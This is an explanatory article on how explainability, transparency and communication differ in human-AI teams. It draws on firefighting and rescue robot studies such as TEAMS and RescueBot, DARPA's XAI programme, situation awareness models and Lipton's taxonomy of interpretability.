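# Explainability as a Requirement for AI Systems, and How It Differs from Transparency and Communication

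## What does an operator need to know about an AI system?

Explainability is an AI system's ability to clarify what it does by giving causes, reasons and relations. Researchers usually discuss it alongside transparency, which means disclosing relevant facts about the system, and communication, which covers any exchange of information between people and machines that work together. The subject matters most for operators, the people who use, supervise or work beside an AI system during a task. Typical operators are pilots, air traffic controllers and rescue crews. They have to act on what the system does as it happens, and they rarely helped build it.

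*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes how the fire brigade of Limburg-Noord, in the Netherlands, used its firefighting robot for the first time on 13 May 2025, at a large fire in a 1,000-square-metre shop. The robot first fought the fire from outside, then drove into parts of the building where hazardous substances made it too dangerous for people to go. A firefighter steered it from a distance.

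An operator needs to understand little about a robot of that kind, because it goes left only when somebody pushes the stick left. But steering by camera gets very hard in smoke and adds work for people who are already busy, so the brigade would like a robot that navigates more on its own. With such a robot, the operator can't tell from a left turn alone why it turned. The robot may have found a clear path, its map may be wrong, or it may be heading for a room the crew has already searched. Each possibility calls for a different response, and the operator can't see through the smoke to find out which it is. Verhagen points out that without explanations, people tend to account for a machine's behaviour by assigning it beliefs and goals, which may be the wrong ones.

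Verhagen built a prototype of such a robot called TEAMS, short for Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching. It is a small wheeled research robot in a mock building, where moving boxes serve as walls, waste bins serve as victims and a blurred camera simulates smoke. The operator marks doors, victims and obstacles on a map. The software then scores every reachable spot from 0 to 1 and proposes the three best as destinations. The operator picks one, the robot drives there by itself, and the cycle repeats. Next to the map, a chart shows how the best and worst destinations compare on the factors behind the score.

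### Tool or teammate?

A human–machine team consists of at least one person and one AI system that work towards a shared goal and depend on each other. However, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, reviewed the literature and found no consistent definition. Some researchers require only coordination on a common task. Others also require the machine to have a high degree of agency, convey its intentions and develop a shared understanding with its human partners, which would exclude most machines now in use.

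The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "team" altogether. He argues that it promises a buddy that designers cannot deliver, and that names such as "supertool" or "tele-bot" make it plainer that the person is in charge. The committee behind the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, took up this objection and kept the word. A soldier relies heavily on a map, the committee observed, but the map has no part of its own to play. Members of a team do, and they need not be equals in ability or authority. (The armed forces have long worked with animals.)

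This dispute matters less to the operator than it may seem. Shneiderman and the committee both want people in charge and worry about what people will wrongly expect of the machine. The committee's conditions for working well with an AI system also apply equally to a supertool. The committee judged that a person and an AI system will do no better together than apart unless the person can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with what it supplies, and control it in time.

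### What the operator has to keep in mind

The first of them has two parts, because understanding what is going on now is different from understanding how a system works in general.

The first part is usually called situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. For example, a firefighter perceives that the robot has stopped at a doorway, understands that debris is blocking the way, and projects that it will turn back and lose a minute, so a colleague waiting for the room to be checked will have to wait longer. Each level depends on the one before it, but a display can support the first level without supporting the others. A live camera image shows the firefighter that the robot has stopped, but she has to work out for herself what that means and what will happen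 next.

The National Academies note that Endsley later counted 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed. A count of positive findings shows that the link turns up widely, but not how strong it is. In a team, each person needs the awareness that their own job requires. Holland High Tech's *Reconnaissance robot and fire brigade* (2026) describes a Dutch training exercise in which the crew working with a robot included an officer on duty and an adviser on hazardous substances. The adviser may care about a sensor reading that would only distract the officer.

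The second part is the mental model, a person's lasting, simplified picture of how a system works. Situation awareness fades when the fire is out, but the operator keeps the mental model and can use it to predict what the system will do. A firefighter who has learned that TEAMS favours nearby doors with a victim close by can guess its next proposal. A mental model can be wrong and still work. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, repeats an old example of people who press the "clear" key on a calculator many more times than they need to. The same review warns that wrong models are hard to correct once they have formed. Researchers disagree on whether models change gradually or in spurts, when a new model replaces the old one.

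Team members have a shared mental model when they hold similar models of the task and of one another, which lets them anticipate each other without asking. A field study of 71 military combat teams, cited in the review, found that this similarity predicted team performance. But similar models can still be wrong. Suppose two firefighters both believe that TEAMS avoids heat. They will coordinate smoothly, even though temperature is not among the inputs that Verhagen lists for the system, which are travel time, clutter along the path, and the distances to victims, doors and obstacles.

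All of this adds to the operator's workload, which is the demand that a task places on a person's attention and effort. Too much workload reduces situation awareness. Verhagen showed 26 people without firefighting experience screen recordings of TEAMS and of ordinary remote control, and asked them to rate how heavy the operator's workload looked on a scale from 0 to 100. TEAMS averaged 50 and remote control 39, and many viewers found remote control easier and more intuitive. But four other people drove both robots themselves, and most of them found the joystick more frustrating and demanding than TEAMS. Four people is a very small sample, and the videos ran at 1.6 times normal speed, which probably made the busier interface look more demanding. Still, the contrast makes sense, because onlookers can see how much information an operator has to handle on a screen but can't feel the strain of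 steering through a blurred image.

An operator uses her knowledge of a system to decide whether to rely on it. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe two ways of failing at this. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions no longer hold, and disuse is rejecting a capability that would have helped. A firefighter over-relies on a wrong recommendation if she accepts the system's top-ranked destination when she can hear a victim in the next room whom nobody has marked yet. A field study cited by Verhagen illustrates disuse. Operators of a disaster-response robot briefly tried its semi-autonomous mode, then went back to full manual control. The researchers suspected, but had not tested, that the operators distrusted the mode because they could not see what the robot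 was doing.

An operator can't check everything an AI system does. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand completely. The operator therefore needs to know enough to judge when she should follow the system, but doesn't need a full account of how it works.

### Why depending on each other creates a need for information

How much an operator needs to know about an AI system depends on what the operator and the system need from each other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for designing robots that work with people. The method starts from capacity, which is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do a job competently alone. Anyone who lacks part of this capacity is dependent on others. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties to a joint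 activity use to manage these dependencies.

Some of these relationships are required. The firefighter cannot enter the toxic room and TEAMS cannot recognise a victim, so neither can do the search alone. Others are opportunistic, meaning the job would get done without them, but less well. For example, a robot might report that it is running late, or a firefighter might warn that the floor ahead looks weak. Johnson and colleagues think, from experience, that how a team handles these opportunistic relationships is often what separates great teams from good ones, but they give no measurements.

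Solving one dependency can create another. A blind person who gets a guide dog to make up for lack of sight must then be able to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, when a firefighting robot takes over navigation, the operator no longer has to steer it with a joystick, but now needs to know where it is heading and have a way to change its course.

Johnson and colleagues sort the new needs under three names:

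- **Observability:** each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, visible to the other. TEAMS shows the robot's map and the objects on it.
- **Predictability:** each party acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. A firefighter can send a colleague to the east corridor if she can count on the robot staying in the west one.
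- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, by an order or by something as slight as a warning. In TEAMS the operator chooses among three destinations. One of the people who tried it complained that this was too little, since it allowed only small steps.

An operator may be unable to see what a system is doing, understand its decisions, or control it, and each can happen without the others. Johnson and colleagues discuss a field study in which scientists worked remotely with a robot in the desert. The scientists could not watch it carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They also could not tell why it had made certain decisions, and they had no authority over some of its actions.

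To work out what a particular team needs, designers using the method break the task into steps and list the capacities each step requires. For each capacity, they rate whether the one doing the work can manage it reliably, most of the time, only in part, or not at all. Then they rate whether a teammate's help would be indispensable, make the result more reliable, save effort, or add nothing. Wherever help is possible, some information has to pass between the two. In TEAMS, for example, the operator recognises victims because the firefighters whom Verhagen consulted considered this something they could do themselves. The robot ranks destinations partly by the operator's marks, so this division of labour requires a display that shows her which marks it is currently using.

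The aim is to give operators enough information. Johnson and colleagues state that designers should not try to maximise observability, predictability or directability, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

### Why machine learning makes this harder

TEAMS is an easy case in one respect, because its scores come from 22 rules that Verhagen drew from conversations with firefighters. One rule is, roughly, that a spot has very high attraction if it is quick to reach, near a door and near a victim. Anyone who wants to know why the robot proposed that spot can look up the rules that applied.

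Gunning and Aha (2019) recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the first AI systems mostly worked by logical inference and could print a trace of their steps as an explanation. These traces did not give users what they needed, because a summary of a program's inner workings is not by itself an explanation that a person can use. The systems also failed too easily in complex real-world conditions.

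A machine learning system builds its own internal model from examples or trial and error instead of following rules that people wrote. If Verhagen had trained a neural network on thousands of searches, it too might have come to prefer doors near victims. But that preference would be spread across many numbers adjusted during training, with no sentence about doors for the operator to read. Somebody would have to construct the explanation afterwards, and it could be wrong about the system. Gunning and Aha also think that the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain. They illustrate this with a graph they call notional, so it reflects an impression among researchers rather than measured results.

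Learned systems can also change, because a supplier may retrain them or they may go on learning in service. The National Academies therefore want researchers to consider learning-enabled systems as well as static ones. Gunning and Aha also mention concept drift, in which the patterns a system learned gradually stop matching the data it receives. The operator's mental model, however, dates from her training. If a brigade trains its crews in spring and the supplier updates the robot's route-finding in autumn, the crews will still expect the robot to behave as it did in spring. The operator therefore has to keep her knowledge of the system up to date.

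### Where the demand for explainable AI came from

People wanted machines that could explain themselves before machine learning existed, but opaque learned systems made the need urgent, and the military recognized this early. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) report in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, drew up a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The agency had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software that often raises false alarms. The other was an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission and must then decide what to trust it with next time.

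In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) presented prospective researchers with an outline that already listed the psychology of explanation alongside explainable models and the interface. Eleven teams went on to build systems, and a twelfth studied how people explain things to each other and which explanations satisfy them. According to Gunning and Aha, this interest in psychology was one reason the programme was named "explainable" rather than "interpretable" or "transparent". They also insisted that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked. Regulators have since taken up the demand in their own terms.

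Gunning's (2017) programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six things that a user wants to know: why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Only the first two concern a particular decision. The next three concern the system in general, and an operator could learn much about them in training, before any fire breaks out. The list does not include what the system is doing at the moment, which is the first thing a fire crew will ask when its robot is somewhere in the smoke, although an analyst looking at recommendations on a screen has no need to ask it.

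## How do communication, transparency and explainability differ?

A robot communicates when it sends any message, but transparency requires it to disclose what it is doing, and explainability requires it to say why. A robot that beeps at every turn is communicating with its crew. If it also reports that it is heading for the kitchen, it is being transparent about a decision. If it adds that its sensors have picked up two people there, it is explaining that decision. Researchers often use the three terms loosely, so a fire brigade that asks a supplier for one of these features could easily get another.

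### Communication is the exchange itself

*Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019) defines team communication as an exchange of information between two or more members through verbal or nonverbal channels. It extends this definition to exchanges between people and machines, and lists sight, speech, other sounds, gesture and touch as channels. A warning tone, a spoken order and a coloured dot on a map therefore all count as communication. The definition does not require the information to be useful or the receiver to understand it.

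Some communication takes place without any message. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, separate explicit communication, in which one member sends a message and another acknowledges it, from implicit communication, in which information passes less directly. A firefighter who sees the robot stop at a doorway learns something even though the robot sent nothing. Shared mental models let human teams coordinate this way. Barnes and colleagues thought that machines were poor at it, and they pointed out that even an explicit instruction leaves a lot unsaid. Somebody who tells a robot to "put a glass of water down" does not want the robot to drop it, or to leave it on the floor. (Language models have become much better at filling such gaps since 2019.)

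The operator also communicates to the machine, by joystick, button, voice or hand signal. Baker and colleagues describe gloves with motion sensors that let people send a robot 21 different hand gestures, which it recognised with more than 95% accuracy. They also describe wearable sensors that would let a firefighter, for example, communicate without deliberate action, by transmitting heart rate or skin conductance, from which a machine might infer stress or workload.

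Communication is only the exchange of messages, so more of it does not necessarily make a system clearer. A search robot could greet the crew, confirm each order and report every half minute that it is working on the task, and still leave the crew not knowing which room it is in. Such a robot may be worse than a silent one because its messages take up the crew's attention.

### What the system does: disclosing and clarifying

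Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) set out to distinguish transparency, explainability, interpretability and understandability from one another in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*. In a small literature survey, they had found that researchers had defined each term at least once as how understandable a system is to people. The framework, which Verhagen reused almost unchanged in the 2026 dissertation, deals mainly with systems that pursue goals, such as robots, and less with algorithms that classify data.

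In this framework, transparency means disclosing the relevant elements of a system so that users can access and use the information. Functional elements are the system's goals, knowledge, beliefs, decisions and actions. A robot discloses one when it reports that it is going to the kitchen. Outward elements are the reasons for developing the system, its design choices and its intended users, for example that a robot was designed for trained firefighters.

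Outward elements can change what a message means, though they may seem minor. In one of the paper's examples, a robot gives no safety instructions, on the assumption that its user is a firefighter who already knows them. A volunteer unaware of that assumption might take the lack of a warning to mean that the room is safe.

Explainability means clarifying what the system has disclosed by giving causes and showing how one element relates to others. Verhagen and colleagues associate transparency with "what" questions and explainability with "how" and "why" questions. If a rescue robot discloses that its goal is to save all children first, a teammate could reasonably conclude that the building contains many children and few adults. But the robot has this goal because of a built-in norm that children are the most vulnerable. A crew leader who drew the teammate's conclusion might call off the search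 for adults too early, and the disclosed goal alone would not correct the mistake.

Verhagen and colleagues describe both transparency and explainability as active and objective. Both are active because the system does something to increase the user's knowledge, and objective because what it does does not depend on the user's state of mind. The robot sends the same sentence about the kitchen to a veteran and to a trainee, and an engineer can confirm this in the software.

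### What the user can know: three classes of system

A system is interpretable to the degree that its users can gain knowledge from what it discloses and draw their own explanations. It is understandable to the degree that they know how the disclosed elements depend on each other. In the framework, interpretability and understandability are subjective because they vary with the user's background knowledge, and passive because they describe what users know rather than what the system does.

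Interpretable and understandable systems differ mainly in how much effort they require from the user. The user of an interpretable system has to infer the connections, and may infer them wrongly, whereas an understandable system provides them. This means designers can change what a system discloses and clarifies, but they have to measure users' understanding to find out whether it has improved.

Together, the four terms define three classes of system, which Verhagen and colleagues illustrate with a robot and a person searching a collapsed house. If the robot neither discloses nor clarifies its decision to search the kitchen, it is incomprehensible to its teammate. If it discloses the decision, it becomes interpretable, and the teammate may guess that something in the kitchen is urgent. If it adds that its sensors show two trapped people there, it becomes understandable. Transparency therefore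 makes an incomprehensible system interpretable, and explainability then makes it understandable.

"Incomprehensible" is a strong word for a robot that somebody can watch driving into a kitchen, since they can learn something from its movements. The framework leaves out what people learn from a robot's body and movements, though the paper lists this as something to add later. The omission matters less in smoke, where the crew can't see the robot.

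The classes also fit single pieces of information better than whole machines. A robot might explain its route, report its battery level without explaining it, and disclose nothing about the age of its map. It would be understandable with respect to its route, interpretable with respect to its battery, and incomprehensible with respect to its map. An operator used to good explanations of the route might not notice that anything was missing.

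Disclosure does not always produce knowledge either. If the firefighting robot TEAMS printed the value of every scoring rule for every reachable spot several times a minute, an engineer could use that log to reconstruct the whole search the next day. The operator, who has seconds to choose a destination, would get nothing from it. Baker and colleagues say more generally that the same system can be transparent to one user and opaque to another, although they use "transparent" for what the user understands, which would be "interpretable" in the framework.

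It is unclear whether Verhagen and colleagues would call such a log transparent. They treat disclosure as independent of the user, which suggests that they would, but their definition also requires that the information is relevant and that users can exploit it. Calling the log transparent is more helpful in practice because it locates the fault. The supplier has disclosed the facts, but the display does not present them in a form that this operator can use.

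### RescueBot's messages

A year later, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, built robots that differed in these ways. RescueBot, a virtual robot, works with a human participant to search nine areas of a simple grid world. They have ten minutes to find eight injured victims, including a dog and a cat, and bring them to a drop zone in a fixed order. In the more demanding of two tasks, RescueBot may not carry critically injured adults. It also can't tell an injured boy from an injured girl, so it needs help to identify which one it has found.

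One version of the robot was silent except when it needed help. A transparent version reported what it knew, what it was doing and what it had decided or suggested. An explainable version sent the same messages with reasons, and a fourth adapted its messages to the situation. The robot followed the same rules for searching and rescuing in every version. The table shows what participants received in four situations, with invented details filling the blanks that the original wording leaves for the area and the victim.

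| Situation | Silent robot | Transparent robot | Explainable robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sets off to fetch a victim | No message | "Moving to area 3" | The same, plus "to pick up the elderly woman" |
| The robot sets off to look for a victim | No message | "Moving to area 3" | The same, plus "to search for the elderly woman" and the fact that area 3 is the closest unsearched area |
| Somebody critically injured needs carrying | "You should pick up the man in area 3" | The same request | The same, plus "because I am forbidden to carry critically injured adults" |
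| The robot finds an injured baby | "You should clarify the gender of the injured baby in area 3" | The same request | The same, plus "because I am unable to distinguish them" |

The first two rows show what a reason can add. The transparent robot sends the same message in both. The message truthfully discloses the robot's movement, but the participant can't tell whether the robot is on its way to fetch the elderly woman or only looking for her. If it is on its way to fetch her, the participant can look for the next victim. If it is only looking for her, the participant might do well to search for her somewhere else.

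In the third row, even the silent robot discloses that there is a man to pick up, but the participant may wonder why the robot doesn't pick him up itself. Giving the reason answers that question and also helps in later cases. A participant who knows that RescueBot may not carry critically injured adults can go straight to the next one without waiting for a request, because the reason has become part of their mental model. The request alone is of no further use once the man is at the drop zone.

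Reasons also show how firm a request is. RescueBot sometimes suggests that the participant pick up a victim, and the explainable version adds that the area is far away and that the participant can move faster. This is an opportunistic dependency, because the robot can do the job itself and a busy participant can decline and lose only some time. The request to carry a critically injured man is a required dependency, because he will be left there if the participant declines. The transparent robot marks the difference only by writing "I suggest" instead of "You should", which is easy to miss under time pressure.

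An explanation can be useless in the same way as the search robot's chatter or the log of rule values. When the explainable robot has dropped off a victim, it reports the delivery and adds that this was the current victim to rescue. The addition is an explanation by the framework's definition because it relates an action to a goal, but the participant learns almost nothing from it, having already known the order in which the victims must arrive.

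### Can a system explain without disclosing?

A system cannot be explainable without being transparent, if one accepts the definition that Verhagen and colleagues give. They define explainability as clarifying elements that the system has disclosed, so a system that discloses nothing has nothing to clarify. They don't raise the question themselves, but RescueBot's messages support this conclusion. Without the request in the third row of the table, the message would give only the reason, which is that the robot is forbidden to carry critically injured adults. That reason would be just another disclosed fact, because the decision it explains would be missing. The participant would learn something about the robot, but not that a man is lying in area 3.

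Explanation requires disclosure, but a system can be transparent without explaining anything, like the transparent RescueBot. Both are forms of communication, and Verhagen and colleagues call them "communication styles" in the RescueBot study. Disclosure needs a channel through which the information reaches the user, but a system can communicate without being transparent or explaining anything.

The requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a system has to disclose only the element it explains. A robot that runs on a neural network could report a decision and give a reason for it even if nobody, including the people who built it, could follow the calculation behind it. Under the framework, this robot would still count as explaining its decision, although the reason it gives may not be the real one.

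An explanation such as "Because my sensors show two trapped people" also discloses an observation that the teammate did not have. It is an explanation because it links the observation to the decision, but people can often supply that link themselves. If a robot reported two people in the kitchen and then reported that it was going there, few teammates would need to be told why. A designer who discloses the right two facts together may therefore get most of the benefit of an explanation, so the difference between a transparent system and an explainable one can be small in practice. Stating the link is more valuable where people would guess it wrong, as with the robot that saves children first.

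### What the framework promises

Verhagen and colleagues extend the framework with six things users can do once a system is interpretable or understandable. Their examples again come from the search of the collapsed house.

| Property | What the user can do | Example | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Change or overrule a decision, goal or belief | Send the robot to the basement instead of the kitchen | Transparency |
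| Directability | Accept the decision and guide how the robot carries it out | Have the robot enter the kitchen first to check that it is safe | Transparency |
| Contestability | Dispute a decision or the reasoning behind it | Object that a baby is trapped in the basement | Explainability |
| Predictability | Estimate what the system will do or decide | Expect the robot to go wherever it detects people | Explainability |
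| Verifiability | Check that the reasoning sounds valid | Judge whether a concern for vulnerable people justifies saving children first | Explainability |
| Traceability | Find the cause of a decision | Attribute the choice of the kitchen to a sensor detection | Explainability |

They add that explanations improve the first two as well. Directability has a narrower meaning here than in the work of Johnson and colleagues, who use it for any influence one party has on what another does. Verifiability here means only that a person finds the reasoning plausible, not that anybody has proved the software correct.

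The most convincing argument for explanations is that they help people judge whether to contest a decision. A teammate who knows only that the robot has chosen the kitchen can overrule it, but can't tell whether overruling it would be a mistake. Once the robot gives its reason, the teammate can weigh two trapped people in the kitchen against a baby in the basement, and may decide the robot was right.

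The claim about control is harder to accept. Disclosing a decision doesn't give anyone the means to change it; someone has to build those means and grant the authority to use them. An operator can also press an emergency stop without knowing anything about the robot's plans. Disclosure helps people use their control well, but that is a more modest claim.

Verhagen and colleagues' treatment of predictability does not quite fit with the rest of their paper. In their extended framework, they hold that transparency alone does not make a system predictable. But earlier, when they discuss a framework by Sanneman and Shah in which one kind of explanation covers what a system might do next, they say that disclosing the next action counts as transparency. A teammate who knows the robot's next action can predict it. The two statements agree only if predictability means working out what the robot would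 do in a situation it has not reported on. Knowing the reason for the robot's actions does help with that. For example, someone who knows that the robot goes wherever it detects people can predict what it will do in a house that neither of them has entered.

The paper discusses how to evaluate the framework, but it presents no data. It turns the framework into four claims and proposes a way to test them in a simulated rescue:

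1. Explainability gives users more complete knowledge of the system than transparency does.
2. More knowledge leads to better collaboration and eventually to better team performance.
3. Transparency makes a system controllable and directable, but none of the other four things.
4. Explainability makes it contestable, predictable, verifiable and traceable.

For the first claim, Verhagen and colleagues prefer an objective test, in which the experimenter freezes the simulation and asks, for example, which room the robot will search next. For the third and fourth, their example is a set of statements for users to rate, such as "I feel like I can predict the system's next action". A user could agree with that statement and still predict its actions wrongly every time. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only users whose understanding matches the system, not those who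 falsely believe they understand it. Researchers cannot distinguish these two groups from such ratings, so the ratings are a poor way to test the claims.

The RescueBot experiment gave the first claim little support. Verhagen and colleagues found no evidence that adding reasons to disclosure raised participants' ratings of how well they understood the robot. However, these ratings don't measure what participants actually knew, and Verhagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons may have added too little information in that task. The claim is still plausible. Even if it is false, the distinction between disclosing and clarifying is useful, because designers can use it to identify what they are adding to a display and experimenters can use it to vary one thing at a time.

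### Transparency from human to machine

Holder, Huang and colleagues argue in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that information has to go both ways between people and machines. They define bi-directional transparency as the ability of both people and AI agents to access the information they need about the team and their interdependent work, understand what it means, and project what follows from it. These are the three levels of situation awareness, applied to the machine as well as the person.

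Participants working with RescueBot could press buttons to report what they were doing, what they were about to do and what they had found, and the robot changed its plans accordingly. If a participant reported going to the area that RescueBot was about to search, the robot went to the next closest area. If a participant announced that they would pick up a victim, the robot moved on to the next victim. But reports of a victim's location gave only the area, not the exact spot, so RescueBot still had to explore the room.

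The buttons covered actions, findings and answers to the robot's questions, but not reasons. In the framework's terms, participants could be transparent to RescueBot but could not explain anything to it. This mattered little in a ten-minute task with fixed rules, but in longer operations a reason can be as useful to a machine as to a person. Barnes and colleagues give an example in which planning software has chosen a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot is running late and the matter has become more urgent. The human can order a drone to go instead and let the software work out the consequences, or she can raise the weight the software gives to timeliness and look at the revised plan.

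An order to send the drone determines where the drone goes. A human who raises the weight on timeliness tells the software what she cares about, and the software can apply that to its next choice too. Similarly, the participant who has learned why RescueBot won't carry a patient can apply that reason to the next patient. Barnes and colleagues insist that the human remains the senior partner in either case. They also describe IMPACT, a US military project in which operators entered their priorities and the software returned several plans. A display showed how each plan measured up against those priorities, so an operator could see whether the software had taken them into account.

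Much of what people disclose to a machine does not reach it directly. According to Holder and colleagues, users' feedback may go to customer service, online forums or expert colleagues, and it must then reach the designers if they are to improve the product. They also ask what happens when a person and a machine disagree about the best course of action, and whether the system lets either of them pass on the reasons for future cases. Little research had addressed these matters, and they repeat an observation from 2020 that far fewer studies had examined the direction from user to machine than the reverse.

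Human-to-machine transparency is easy to confuse with robot-of-human transparency, a term from Lyons's *Being Transparent about Transparency*. Lyons uses the term for a system showing users what it has registered about them or their teamwork, and distinguishes it from robot-to-human transparency, which is information the system needs to present to its users. In both, the information goes from the machine to the person. One of RescueBot's messages is an example of robot-of-human transparency. When the explainable robot finds a victim where the participant had reported one, it adds "because you told me" that the victim was there. The participant learns that the report arrived and that the robot acted on it. The silent robot stored and used the same reports in the same way, but its partners had to infer this from its actions.

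## Why do researchers draw the lines in different places?

Verhagen and colleagues treat reasons as an addition to transparency. Many other researchers count reasons as part of transparency, and some use the word to mean something else. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, call transparency a "suitcase" word, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings. Some of the researchers they review equate transparency with predictability, while others define it as a robot explaining its actions. People who build exoskeletons call a machine transparent when it follows the wearer's movements without any resistance the wearer can feel, which is nearly the opposite of a machine that keeps reporting on itself.

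Researchers also differ on where explainability fits. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) treats it as one of several factors that produce transparency, alongside the usability of the display. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) also treats explainability as a means to transparency, and notes that researchers have no final consensus on what transparency is.

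Some of these differences are just loose usage. But in three accounts, researchers had good reason to depart from the disclose-or-clarify framework because they were solving different problems.

### What should the display show?

Chen and colleagues wanted to know what a machine should tell its operator so that she can stay aware of what it is doing. In 2014 they proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which takes Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and asks what information would support each. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sets out the levels:

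- **Level 1** covers the machine's current state, goals, intentions and plans, which help the operator perceive what it is doing.
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account, which helps her understand why.
- **Level 3** covers the outcomes it predicts, its chances of success and its uncertainty about both, which help her project what comes next.

At level 1, RescueBot, the virtual rescue robot, would report "Moving to area 3". At level 2, it would add that area 3 is the closest unsearched area. At level 3, it would also say that it expects to finish there in a minute, with 80% confidence.

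This model includes reasons in transparency because understanding is the middle level of situation awareness, and a display without reasons would leave the operator to reach that understanding on her own. In the 2018 paper's example, a planning system reports that its plan accounts for three constraints, but the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. She can tell the system to ignore it. If the system had shown only the plan, she might never have noticed that it was worse than necessary.

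Chen and colleagues also define transparency as a quality of the interface, based on how well it lets an operator understand the machine's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. So the same robot could be transparent through one screen but not another.

Unlike the levels of awareness, the three levels of information are independent, so a designer could show a forecast without a reason. However, the content of each level affects the others. The 2018 paper illustrates this with a vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. If the vehicle chooses the tree, its forecast has to show it reaching the tree and not the sign, and its reasoning has to be about the route to the tree. If it meets an obstacle, the forecast changes, and the vehicle may have to choose a new plan. If a screen updated the plan a few seconds before the forecast, the operator would see a plan and a forecast that contradict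 each other.

### When can the operator use it?

The National Academies committee started from the fact that people have limited time. It uses "system transparency" to mean how understandable and predictable a system is, and divides it into two parts. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of the system's actions. Explainability provides information "in a backward-looking manner" on the logic, factors or reasoning behind those actions.

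This division matches the one between situation awareness and the mental model. The committee thought that under time pressure, people decide mainly from the live display, and explanations mostly improve their mental models, which helps them the next time. For example, a firefighter who learns in the debriefing why her robot avoided the stairs can use that knowledge at the next fire. When there is time to read and think, both the display and explanations can influence the decision at hand.

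Endsley draws the same line in her own work. *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019) describes explainability as often backward-looking, focused on why, and separate from the system's actions, whereas transparency is real-time, broader, and part of the operator's interface. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) calls the best display transparency "current and prospective" and explainable AI "primarily retrospective". *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) adds that a live display can show operators changes in a learning system that they have not kept up with.

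The division works well for status displays and debriefings, but it is less clear how to classify a short reason that appears while the system is acting. The committee addressed this problem in a footnote. Someone who anticipates a question may give the reason along with a decision, or even before announcing it. The committee says this explanation still comes "after" the decision, because the explainer has already made it. That is true, but it makes nearly every reason backward-looking, including one that the operator reads in time to act on.

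Endsley's own lists don't settle the matter either. Her 2019 slides include "why is it doing that?" among the things people need to understand about an autonomous system, right after what it is doing in real time. Her 2023 list of what a system must make transparent includes what the system perceives, how it interprets this, its goals, its projected actions, how well it is performing, and how confident it is, but not its reasons for particular actions. She discusses those under explainability, where she writes that a system must be able to tell the user why it acts as it does in each case.

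### Can a person follow the model?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) wrote about researchers rather than operators. He wanted to know what they meant when they said that simple statistical models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He found several meanings and sorted them into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post hoc explanations are any other information people can get from the model, such as a written justification, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most, or a set of similar past cases. Lipton uses "interpretability" for both groups, so his term is much broader than interpretability in the disclose-or-clarify framework.

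He distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

**Simulatability** means that a person can take in the whole model at once and, given the inputs and parameters, work through every calculation to the same output in a reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than on its type. A decision tree with thousands of branches fails, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. He also notes that a tree can be enormous even though each decision follows only a short path through it, so one might measure either the size of the whole model or the work needed for one prediction. The 22 rules of the firefighting robot TEAMS are probably few enough for a patient person to score one spot by hand, but nobody could do it for every reachable spot during a fire.

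**Decomposability** means that each part of the model makes sense on its own. For example, one branch of a medical decision tree might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The inputs must also be meaningful, which rules out models that run on heavily processed or anonymous data. Lipton warns against relying on this too much. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so someone who reads that weight alone could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

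**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the procedure that trains the model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton wrote that deep learning offered no such guarantee. Such a guarantee matters to an operator whose supplier keeps retraining the system, although it would never appear on her screen.

Later authors have kept Lipton's three terms but changed the meaning of the last, algorithmic transparency. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines it as openness of the path from input to output, which describes the finished model, not its training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI* (Arrieta et al., 2019) holds that a simulatable model is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent too. This doesn't follow from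 Lipton's definitions, because a neural network could be small enough to calculate by hand even though nobody can guarantee what its training would produce on new data.

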